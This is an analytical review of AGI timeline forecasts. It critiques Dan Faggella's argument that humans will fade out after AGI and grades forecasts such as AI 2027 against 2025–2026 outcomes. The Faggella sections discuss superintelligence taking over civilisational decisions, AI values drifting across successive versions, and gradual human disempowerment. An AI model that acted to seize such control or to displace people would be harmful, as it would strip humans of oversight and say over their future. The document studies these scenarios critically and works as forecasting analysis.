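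One objection is that AI company leaders profit from forecasting early dates. A company that seems close to AGI finds it easier to raise money and hire people, and a leader who said AGI was twenty years away would lose investors and recruits to a rival. Critics compare the forecasts with Elon Musk's promises, repeated almost every year from 2015, that Tesla was about a year from fully self-driving cars.

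The companies' incentives are mixed, however, because saying that a dangerous technology is two years off also invites regulation. Nor have they always given investors the most optimistic forecasts. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly projected revenue of $100–120 billion for 2029, which critics thought far too low for a company that expected AGI. By October 2026, the industry as a whole was earning revenue at that annual rate.

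Defenders of short timelines also reply that people who have left the companies give similar dates. Kokotajlo is the best example, since he left OpenAI and now works at a nonprofit. Aschenbrenner is a weaker example because he stands to gain if investors believe in AGI by 2027, though he has no reason to flatter his old employer. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he then founded an investment fund for AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Former employees are also a selected group, because people who thought AGI was far away were less likely to join OpenAI.

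Writers who run no AI company are a better comparison. Patel's median is 2032, Alexander's is 2034 and Ord's is 2038, and Todd thinks AGI more likely than not by 2035. Their definitions differ, but all four give later dates than the laboratory leaders and much earlier ones than the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about full automation of labour. Adding several years to the leaders' dates seems fair, but the incentive objection gives no reason to add decades.

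### How "long" timelines became short

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described how timelines had shifted in her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, she observed, a short timeline meant that advanced AI might arrive in ten or twenty years, so people should start preparing. A long one meant there was no sign that it would arrive in the next thirty years, and perhaps not this century. Now people with short timelines talk about the next few years, and many sceptics say ten or twenty, which used to count as short.

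She cites a 2016 essay that used 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. In 2025 Erdil, arguing for late dates, gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. The milestones aren't identical, but this leading sceptic's probability was about three times the one the 2016 essay had defended at length.

Part of the change comes only from the passage of time. Someone who said "thirty years" in 2016 meant 2046, and Erdil's median in 2025 was 2045, so a person could have gone from thirty years to twenty without changing their mind. But views have also changed, since people with long timelines used to treat thirty years as a minimum, and Erdil treats a similar date as the middle of his range. He has since given a median of 2040 for full automation, which is five years earlier even though the milestone is, if anything, harder.

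Other sceptics have moved too, though not always by a measurable amount. LeCun said in 2022 that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this within months. In 2024 he put human-level AI at least a decade away and probably much more. Todd now quotes him as expecting AGI in "several years", but Todd was already quoting that phrase in 2025, and it could mean a decade. *Updating my AI timelines* shows the direction more clearly, since its author had offered to bet against people with short timelines and moved substantially towards their view within the same year.

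Benson-Tilsen has kept to later dates, but in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he argues only that AGI isn't very likely to come very soon. He adds that people should prepare for its arrival in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten.

Ord thinks choosing between the camps is a mistake. He points out that Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probability curves from 2023 overlapped a good deal despite their very different medians, and that by early 2026 Kokotajlo's had moved later and Erdil's earlier. The curves stopped converging when Kokotajlo's dates moved sharply earlier again during 2026. Ord's own 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. He says a policymaker who understood such a forecast would conclude that nobody really knows when it will happen.

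The shift Toner described has also occurred mostly among people who follow AI closely. In 2025, a room of computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". Erdil noted the same year that economists such as William Nordhaus still thought AI might take more than a century to surpass people at nearly everything.

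## Dan Faggella's argument that humans will soon be superseded

Dan Faggella attributes the physicists' laughter to avoidance. He thinks most people who work near AI avoid facing where it leads because the answer is too hard to live with. Most forecasters predict only when AI will reach a certain capability, but Faggella thinks AGI is close and that humanity will fade out not long after it arrives.

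Faggella founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a market research firm that studies how banks, drug developers and other large businesses use AI. He also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what kind of intelligence should come after humans. He has interviewed nearly a thousand AI researchers and executives, and he draws on those conversations more than on test scores or computing trends.

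### The four claims

Faggella makes his argument across several interviews. Put in order, it runs:

1. AGI will come sooner than many people expect. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, reports this as Faggella's position. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a podcast from May 2024, Faggella says that AGI is probably no longer a hundred years away.
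2. Once AGI exists, it won't be long before "humanity would be attenuated. So we would fade out", as he said on Sutner's podcast. He calls this most likely, not certain.
3. Existing technology would transform work and daily life even if all development stopped. He told the podcaster John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that people "haven't seen even 2%" of what the insurance industry would look like if someone rebuilt it from the ground up with today's tools.
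4. Most experts avoid the conclusion because it is so uncomfortable. They want to go to bed believing that their children will still be enjoying the family's lake house in twenty years.

Faggella's conclusion depends on AGI arriving soon and on people fading out once it has. His claim about existing technology is a fallback, since it could be true even if AGI never came. He uses the claim about avoidance to explain why so many well-informed people disagree with him.

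### What "soon" means

In these interviews Faggella says where he thinks things are heading but doesn't give a year. He comes closest in a parting remark to Koetsier in early 2024. Koetsier said he looked forward to seeing how things developed over the next 5 to 30 years, and Faggella answered, "We may only have two or three." He didn't say what would happen then. Taken literally, the remark pointed to 2026 or 2027, but it sounds more like a joke than a forecast.

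Faggella was a little more definite with the Future of Life Institute's host, who suggested that long-term questions become urgent if AGI is 10 or 15 years away. He replied that he now saw them as near-term too, and later called humanity's attenuation "imminent". He never explicitly endorsed the host's estimate, which would put AGI at about 2034 to 2039.

The forecast "sooner than many people expect" is hard to score because expectations keep changing. A prediction of AGI by 2045 would have sounded early to many researchers in 2016 but fairly ordinary by 2023.

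The date matters to Faggella because he wants people to choose what replaces them. He calls an intelligence a "worthy successor" if one would willingly hand it the future. His own version would be conscious, keep exploring new kinds of value, and survive dangers that might kill humans. He doesn't think a worthy successor will appear automatically, and he opposes racing to build the first system that looks like AGI. If AGI is ten years away rather than a century, people have much less time to decide what should replace them, and whoever wins the race may settle the question by accident.

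### Emerj's polls

Faggella's firm has asked researchers for dates at least twice. Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* reports the views of 32 researchers with doctorates on when computer intelligence will surpass human intelligence, with profound consequences. It says that 45% chose a date before 2060, 34% a later date and 21% probably never. It also says that 62% chose a date before 2100 and that the most popular period, 2036 to 2060, attracted 24%. These percentages fit 29 answers, not 32, so three people may have skipped the question. Subtracting one figure from another gives the full spread:

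| Answer | Share | Number of people, if 29 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2036 | 21% | 6 |
| 2036–2060 | 24% | 7 |
| 2061–2100 | 17% | 5 |
| After 2100 | 17% | 5 |
| Probably never | 21% | 6 |

Emerj describes the answers as leaning towards a date before 2100, and perhaps before 2060. But the median of the 29 answers was 2061 to 2100, if "never" counts as later than any date. The sample is also so small that, even if Emerj had picked it at random, the true share who would say "before 2060" could have been anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

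Emerj did not pick its respondents at random, and it admits that people who expect an early singularity may have been more likely to reply. It also gave respondents no way to express uncertainty. Someone who thought 2050 and 2090 about equally likely had to choose one.

The write-up is undated but probably appeared between 2017 and 2020, because it discusses AI Impacts' first survey, published in 2017, and describes the two surveys it uses for comparison as less than four years old. The poll therefore records what some researchers thought before ChatGPT. It can't show that AGI is coming sooner than they expected without separate evidence that AGI is coming soon.

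Emerj also misread Müller and Bostrom's survey. It first reports correctly that the median year by which respondents were 90% confident of human-level AI was 2075, meaning that half of them gave it at least a 90% chance of arriving by then. A few paragraphs later, Emerj says that half gave a 90% chance of AGI arriving *after* 2075, which is nearly the opposite. The mistake makes Emerj's own group look much more hopeful than Müller and Bostrom's. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI even odds by 2040, and a 75% chance of greatly surpassing humans within thirty years of its arrival. Adding thirty years to 2040 gives 2070, which is in the same period as Emerj's middle answer, so the two groups may hardly have differed.

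The other poll is even harder to use. For *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?*, Emerj asked 33 researchers, many of them past interview guests, for the date by which they were 90% confident that AI would be capable of self-aware consciousness. A date that someone is 90% sure of comes later than that person's median, often by decades. Emerj withdrew the answers from public view in November 2018, so outsiders can no longer check them. A machine could also do every job without being conscious, so the poll bears on whether a successor would be worthy in Faggella's sense, but hardly at all on when humans will be obsolete.

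Faggella told the Future of Life Institute that seven or eight years earlier he had polled 35 people, whose answers centred on 2060 to 2100. Neither of these polls had exactly 35 respondents. Whichever he meant, his own estimate has since moved to decades earlier than his respondents', and he bases the change on recent progress in AI, not on a newer poll.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people now say that the first of Faggella's claims has come true. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI, and both stand to gain from the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells chips to AI companies.

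Mollick (2026) is more careful in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there. He points out that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks.

A looser definition of AGI makes Faggella's claim about timing more plausible but his claim that humanity will fade out less so. An AI that meets Mollick's definition still needs people to build its data centres, repair its power lines and mine its copper, so humanity will not fade out just because such a system exists. When Faggella explains why people will become irrelevant, he describes minds far beyond AGI in any of the usual senses, a billion times faster and more creative than humans and running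 on computers the size of planets.

So the argument is missing a step, the period of rapid improvement needed to get from an AI that matches experts to one that makes humanity irrelevant. Forecasters disagree about whether that improvement will happen and how fast. Faggella did tell the Future of Life Institute that the next ten years of AI progress would be close enough to a "foom", meaning explosive self-improvement, for his purposes. But he offers this as an impression, without the kind of estimate that the AI Futures Project or Erdil has tried to make.

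### Whether AGI would make humans fade out

Faggella's best argument that humans would fade out if the improvement does happen is that minds come to care about different things as they grow. His example is the change in values between the first fish to leave the water and modern humans. For people to stay safe, concern for human happiness would have to survive every change in every powerful AI. He finds it "unbearably unreasonable" to expect that of any single value.

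The strength of this argument depends on how likely each new version of an AI is to keep the value. If the chance is 99% and the changes are independent, the value has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred versions. If the chance is 99.9%, that rises to 90%. Nobody knows the real figure, and the changes may not be independent. An AI that cared about people and wanted to go on caring about them could check its successors before handing over to them.

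The argument also gives little basis for estimating when people would fade out. At 99% per version, the chance of survival falls to half after about 69 versions, which would take more than thirty years if developers released a new version every six months. For people to fade out soon after AGI, versions would have to follow one another much faster, or the first one would already have to be badly misaligned.

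Faggella does think one drive survives every change. He borrows the philosopher Spinoza's term *conatus* for the urge of every living thing to persist, and he expects AI to have it too. This makes his argument more consistent than it first appears. Evolution favors values that help their holders survive, and looking after humans would probably not help a superintelligence much. But this selection depends on competition. If many AI systems compete for chips and energy, those that spend resources on people may lose. A single system without rivals, or several that agree to limits, would face much less of this pressure.

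The Future of Life Institute's host objected that an AI might take 90% of the galaxy and leave the rest to humans. He added that it might want to establish a custom of sparing predecessors because it could one day meet something stronger than itself, as a new king might let the old one retire. Faggella answered that people have cooperated when it served their interests, and that something so far beyond them might have no such reason. The host's second objection does appeal to self-interest, however, and Faggella granted that he hadn't considered the analogy before. The custom would protect the AI only if the stronger mind knew how the AI had treated its predecessors and cared, and neither man has much evidence on the question.

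Faggella also appeals to history, suspecting that humans must attenuate because everything before them has. Most species that ever lived are extinct, but plenty of simple forms of life have outlasted the arrival of more intelligent ones. His other comparison is more apt. People don't ask goldfinches how to reroute a sewer, he told Koetsier, and a superintelligence would have as little reason to ask people. Goldfinches have no say in human affairs but still exist, so the comparison supports political obsolescence, in which humans are no longer needed to make decisions, much better than it supports their disappearance.

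*On visions of a good future for humanity* makes a similar distinction. It says that a superintelligence would have the *potential* to take over all key decisions about civilisation and every person's fate. That leaves open what the superintelligence would then do with people.

Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, objects to an earlier part of the argument. In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on worthy successors. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Carson told the audience that people could choose to keep AI as "just a tool". If he is right, AGI need not lead to humans fading out. But some of the people who would have to make that choice may not want to. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Vox's reporter that he would accept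 human extinction "on the cosmic level". In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold such views but they are in very influential positions. Humans could therefore fade out partly because a few of them decided it was for the best, which gives Faggella's conclusion some support he doesn't claim.

### If AI stopped improving today

Faggella's claim about existing technology is the easiest to accept, because it doesn't depend on AGI. He doesn't mean the 2% literally, but his job lets him see well how little most large companies have changed. That experience also makes him cautious about speed. He told Koetsier that change in big companies is slow and grinding, which puts him closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than one might expect.

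His example from daily life is screen time. He puts his own at about 16 hours a day, which can't rise much further because he has to sleep, but algorithms can still choose a larger share of what he sees. Someone who spends ten hours a day on screens and lets algorithms pick 40% of what appears sees four hours of material chosen by algorithms. If the share rises to 100%, that becomes ten hours without any more screen time. Faggella expects that software will then stop picking from videos people have made and instead generate whatever each viewer wants. He imagines working at a window that shows a purple sky and a dragon.

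He thinks this needs no fundamental advance, except perhaps better virtual reality. It would matter for obsolescence because machines would also take over providing love, praise and entertainment, which people now get mostly from each other. If many people came to prefer artificial partners, they might have fewer children. But he gives no numbers, and people absorbed in their headsets would still exist and would still have to keep the servers running.

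*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power, which supports Faggella's claim about humans fading out better than changing values do. Faggella interviewed one of the paper's co-authors, David Duvenaud, on The Trajectory. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If machines supply these instead, institutions may slowly stop serving human interests, even if each AI does what its owner asks. This only requires AI to be cheaper and better than human workers, but it could still take decades, depending on how fast employers and governments adopt AI.

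### Whether experts really avoid the subject

Faggella bases his claim that experts avoid facing the prospect that humans will be superseded largely on his conversations with executives. He says many of them have doctorates and have watched AI advance for years, but still assume that life will carry on much as before. He accepts that they may sincerely see the idea as science fiction because the world hasn't changed much in their lifetimes, but he thinks discomfort explains much of their attitude.

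These conversations are weak evidence. Faggella acknowledges that he spent his hour with the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs asking about banking, not the end of humanity. Interviewees who said little about that subject may not have been asked. Knowing how to install AI in a bank also doesn't make someone an expert on how fast AI will improve.

Faggella's best evidence is Yoshua Bengio's change of mind about AI risk. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning and, according to Faggella, probably the most cited living computer scientist. Around 2015, he more or less laughed off an Emerj question about the risk, but he now takes it very seriously. He told Faggella that the systems he was building back then were "so stupid" that he couldn't imagine them becoming dangerous, and that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity.

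Only the second reason is avoidance, and the first is an ordinary mistake about evidence by someone close enough to the systems to see their flaws. It isn't clear how much each contributed. Bengio may have changed his mind mainly because the systems got better, in which case his discomfort made little difference. His discomfort also came from being an inventor who might be to blame, which an executive who merely buys AI has less reason to feel. The account is secondhand and relies on Bengio's memory of his own motives.

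Other people in Faggella's interviews fit the claim badly. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has several children and cares deeply about continuing his family line. By the lake-house theory, he should avoid thinking about humans being superseded. Yet Faggella first interviewed him about AI about 11 years before talking to Koetsier, and Yampolskiy favours very strict controls because he fears that AI will destroy humanity. Love for one's children can evidently lead a person to face the subject as well as avoid it.

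Others stay silent because they reject the premise. Emerj's own write-up quotes Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI, on why he wouldn't answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and said that people who talked of imminent superintelligence ignored AI's history of failure. Dreyfus may have been wrong, but nothing suggests that he was frightened. Few respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave up partway, so AI researchers who start a survey on the subject don't seem to avoid it either.

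The theory is also hard to test, because it can explain an expert's worry as facing the truth and a lack of worry as looking away from it. Faggella told Koetsier that if he wants people's views on life after AGI, he generally has to interview them after they have had the realisation. So he mostly records the opinions of people who already agree that the subject matters.

### Calm experts as evidence about dates

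Even if Faggella is right that people avoid thinking about AGI, their avoidance doesn't show that AGI is near. Patients may refuse to think about cancer because it frightens them, whether or not they have it.

Avoidance can weaken the argument that AGI is probably far off because most experts are calm about it. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far. If it is far, there is a 90% chance that most experts will be calm. If it is near and experts face the facts, the chance is only 30%. Seeing calm experts should then cut the probability that AGI is near from 50% to 25%. But if experts avoid the subject so much that there is an 80% chance of their staying calm even if AGI is near, their calm cuts the probability only to 47%.

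Accounting for avoidance almost cancels the evidence from the experts' calm, but it doesn't raise the probability above the initial 50%. It could do that only if experts were *more* likely to be calm when AGI was near than when it was far, which nobody has argued. The case for a short timeline therefore needs other evidence.

The same reasoning applies to people who expect AGI soon. They may enjoy the thought of living at the most important moment in history, and some have built careers on it. Faggella runs a podcast and a symposium on what comes after humanity, and he regards a worthy successor as a great moral good. None of this shows that he is wrong. He admits that nature and upbringing shape people's convictions, including his own, and compares them to the pins that deflect a ball in pachinko, a Japanese game similar to pinball.

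### What Faggella could answer

Faggella's argument would lose very little without the psychology. Bengio's first reason is more useful to him than the second, because other experts may make the same error. People who work on AI every day notice what it gets wrong, and this may lead them to expect slow progress. Todd compared recent forecasts with results and found that experts had underestimated how fast AI would improve. That is evidence about timing whether or not the experts were afraid. To support his date, Faggella could cite METR's time horizons and its assessment of Anthropic, which are far better evidence than Emerj's polls.

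Faggella has a better answer to Carson on fading out than his argument about values. He thinks the companies' incentives will decide the matter. Someone who expects a rival to build an all-powerful AI anyway will prefer to build it first, even if it may kill everyone. Faggella compares them with Sardanapalus, a legendary king who burned himself with his treasure and his concubines rather than let his enemies take them. He doesn't think AI executives are unusually wicked, and he expects anyone in their place to behave in much the same way. AI would remain a tool only if every developer able to build something more independent refrained, including those who are behind.

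This argument depends on the AI race continuing, not on what a superintelligence would value or on experts' personal feelings. Faggella wants governments to agree, perhaps through the United Nations, on which kinds of AI research to pursue and which to monitor. He isn't optimistic that they will do so before a disaster frightens them into it. If they did agree, AGI could come later than he expects, and people would have more time to decide whether they wanted a successor.

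## How forecasts made since 2020 have turned out

Unlike Faggella, many people have published AI predictions since 2020 with a date or a number attached, and as of December 2026 enough of these can be checked to show some consistent errors. A prediction stated without a probability is either right or wrong, while one stated as a probability is further off the less chance the forecaster gave to what happened.

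### Test scores and mathematics

Forecasters have mostly expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores exceeded the forecasts in that contest and in his follow-up for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that actual performance fell in the "far right tail" of the predictions, meaning forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely. It ranks superforecasters on the platform Hypermind as the least accurate, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

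Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can be checked more exactly, because participants gave probabilities for outcomes that are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave for four AI results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
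| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome that forecasters had given a 2.3% chance in one forecast and 8.6% in another. One such miss would be forgivable, but AI did better than forecast in all four results. These misses are not independent, however, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores.

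Forecasts about unsolved mathematics missed by much more. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median estimate, from a survey run between 18 August and 15 September 2025, was 60% by 2040, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey.

The panel was technically right to think the event more likely than not, but it was badly wrong about the timing. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance over about fifteen years, with the same chance each year, gives it only a 6% chance of happening in the first year. Most panellists probably gave the first year even less, since they expected AI to keep improving. Todd, who joined the panel that August, gave the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

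Other groups did no better. The median forecast in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, 28 years too late. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the solution. Only 17 people had answered, and that question has stricter criteria, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

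Forecasts for the next year have been much better than forecasts for the next five. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected 75% by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

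Todd attributes his misses partly to treating equal gains in points as equal progress. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 6% after another six months and 12% after two years, while doubling every six months gives 8% and 64%. The mistake therefore hardly shows in a short forecast. His other error was assuming that progress might fall back to its slower pace from before 2024, but it has stayed at the faster pace.

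The AI Digest's forecasters were also close on most of the survey's other tests:

| Test | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which is unusually early, yet they underestimated progress on two of the five tests and overestimated it on only one. Some individuals overestimated progress by a wide margin. *2025 in AI predictions* records someone who expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, a high scorer, got 37.2%.

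Within 18 days of LEAP's survey opening, the longest 80% time horizon had nearly reached the level the panel's experts expected by the end of 2026. It was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

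Judging a forecast early can mislead too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called this forecast too conservative on Planned Obsolescence. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is only rough, but with a few weeks left in the year her original forecast looks very good.

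### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future. He didn't expect every detail to come true. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo got the main sequence of developments right. He expected text predictors to become chatbots, chatbots to write "notes to self" before answering (now called chain of thought), and several models to work together in what he called bureaucracies (now called agent frameworks). He expected excitement about chatbots to build through 2023, with enough revenue to pay back training costs of over $100 million. By the end of that year, OpenAI was earning more than $2 billion a year. He predicted that the AI assistant would arrive in 2026, which Collier considers "spot-on",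 and correctly expected no effect on economic growth by then. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users, and now counts billions.

His worst error was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to grow so much that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would be using entirely separate technology. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it continued, and new chip factories opened late. The American restrictions on chip sales to China came in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

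*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the essay's predictions for 2022 through 2024. Of 35 predictions, it rated 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. The share rated totally correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent roughly an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another person could easily get different totals.

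For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 48% as full hits. Kokotajlo's 54%, on predictions up to three years ahead, is therefore better than it sounds, although the two sets may not be equally hard. People also remember his essay because it turned out well, while other 2021 stories that went wrong have attracted no retrospective interviews.

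#### *AI 2027* against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have graded its predictions twice. In February 2026 they compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by then. A score of 100% would mean that progress matched the scenario's pace. They settled on about 65%, and in August, with Brendan Halstead, they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

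| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Its annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Its lead over the nearest US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China brings its AI companies together in a national effort, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

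SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss among the tests. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points when the authors had expected 13. By August they considered public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. They also expected the leading company to have protected itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by mid-2026, and they doubt that any company has. One detail of the China forecast was nearly right. The scenario puts China's best models about six months behind, and the authors' comparison put the real gap at about four.

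Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading is candid, and the method they chose in February, averaging the results by category, lowered their score. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%, mainly because seven of the predictions concern computing power and those did well. *AI 2027* has AI taking over AI research from the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. The choice of method affects how far that date moves, since 65% of the forecast pace would put it in late 2027 and 84% in spring 2027.

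Other grading choices were less neutral. The forecasters scored progress on time horizons at 104% of the predicted pace when they compared it with a typical run of their model, but at 66% when they compared it with the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. The lower figure is fairer because readers saw the graph. The August review also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore have come from a change in which predictions were graded.

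The grade for AI's effect on research had a different problem, which was the choice of starting point. The grade was low mainly because, after METR's first trial with programmers, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. One of them commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that this arguably graded the scenario too harshly. An outsider with a fixed list of questions would not have had to choose between the original and revised estimates.

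By November the same measure had moved from behind the scenario to ahead of it. Using METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead. *AI 2027* projected that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's assessment implies that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to produce that effect.

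Time horizons, by contrast, are behind the scenario. A model run that keeps pace with the scenario reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, at the end of December 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and even Naam's generous estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% is less than a quarter of the 120 hours. The shortfall is larger on real work inside the companies, where Naam finds the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

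A single pace for the whole scenario therefore hides large differences between its predictions. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, which is fair for revenue and the acceleration of research. Those predictions held up even though horizons were much shorter than *AI 2027* assumed would be necessary.

### Company leaders and sceptics

The heads of AI companies have made the best-known predictions of short timelines, and several have been wrong. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had resolved five forecasts and marked one as correct, the forecast about an Olympiad gold medal. Those it marked as incorrect include three made since 2020.

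Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and such an AI is now at least eleven months overdue. Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has arrived, even if correct, would not by itself make Musk's forecast right, because matching most people is a lower standard than being smarter than all of them.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the software industry as a whole. Amodei later maintained that it had come true inside Anthropic, and AI now writes most of Google's production code too, so for the leading companies his date was probably too early by months rather than many years. The prediction was further off in what it suggested about programmers, since people are still involved in most of Google's code changes.

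In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The first year has passed without large effects on employment, but the forecast runs to 2030.

Sam Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger also marks him down for saying that they would, but a forecast worded with "may" could hardly fail, so it deserves little credit or blame. Coding agents did become a business that year. By September, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year.

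OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 is the only short-timeline target that a company says it met on time. OpenAI both defined the goal and judged the result. It later reported that in October, agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That result would be mixed for a human intern, but agents can work on hundreds of tasks at once.

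Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. That fits Amodei's forecast about code fairly well, at least inside the AI companies. The Ledger's score of one in five is a poor guide to how reliable the leaders are in general, because the Ledger deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and one of its misses is a 2016 forecast about radiologists.

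Sceptics have made fewer predictions with dates, so they have had fewer chances to be wrong. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem fourteen months later. Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, which is still open. Yann LeCun's 2022 claim about what text-trained models could never learn turned out to be wrong within months. Sceptics who said only that Musk's date was absurd were right.

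### Money, jobs and public attention

The results since 2020 only partly support the view that forecasters who underestimate AI's test scores will overestimate its effect on the economy. One might expect this pattern because good scores may not make a model useful. Dwarkesh Patel has argued roughly the same thing, that models become impressive as quickly as optimists predict but become useful as slowly as pessimists predict.

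| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |

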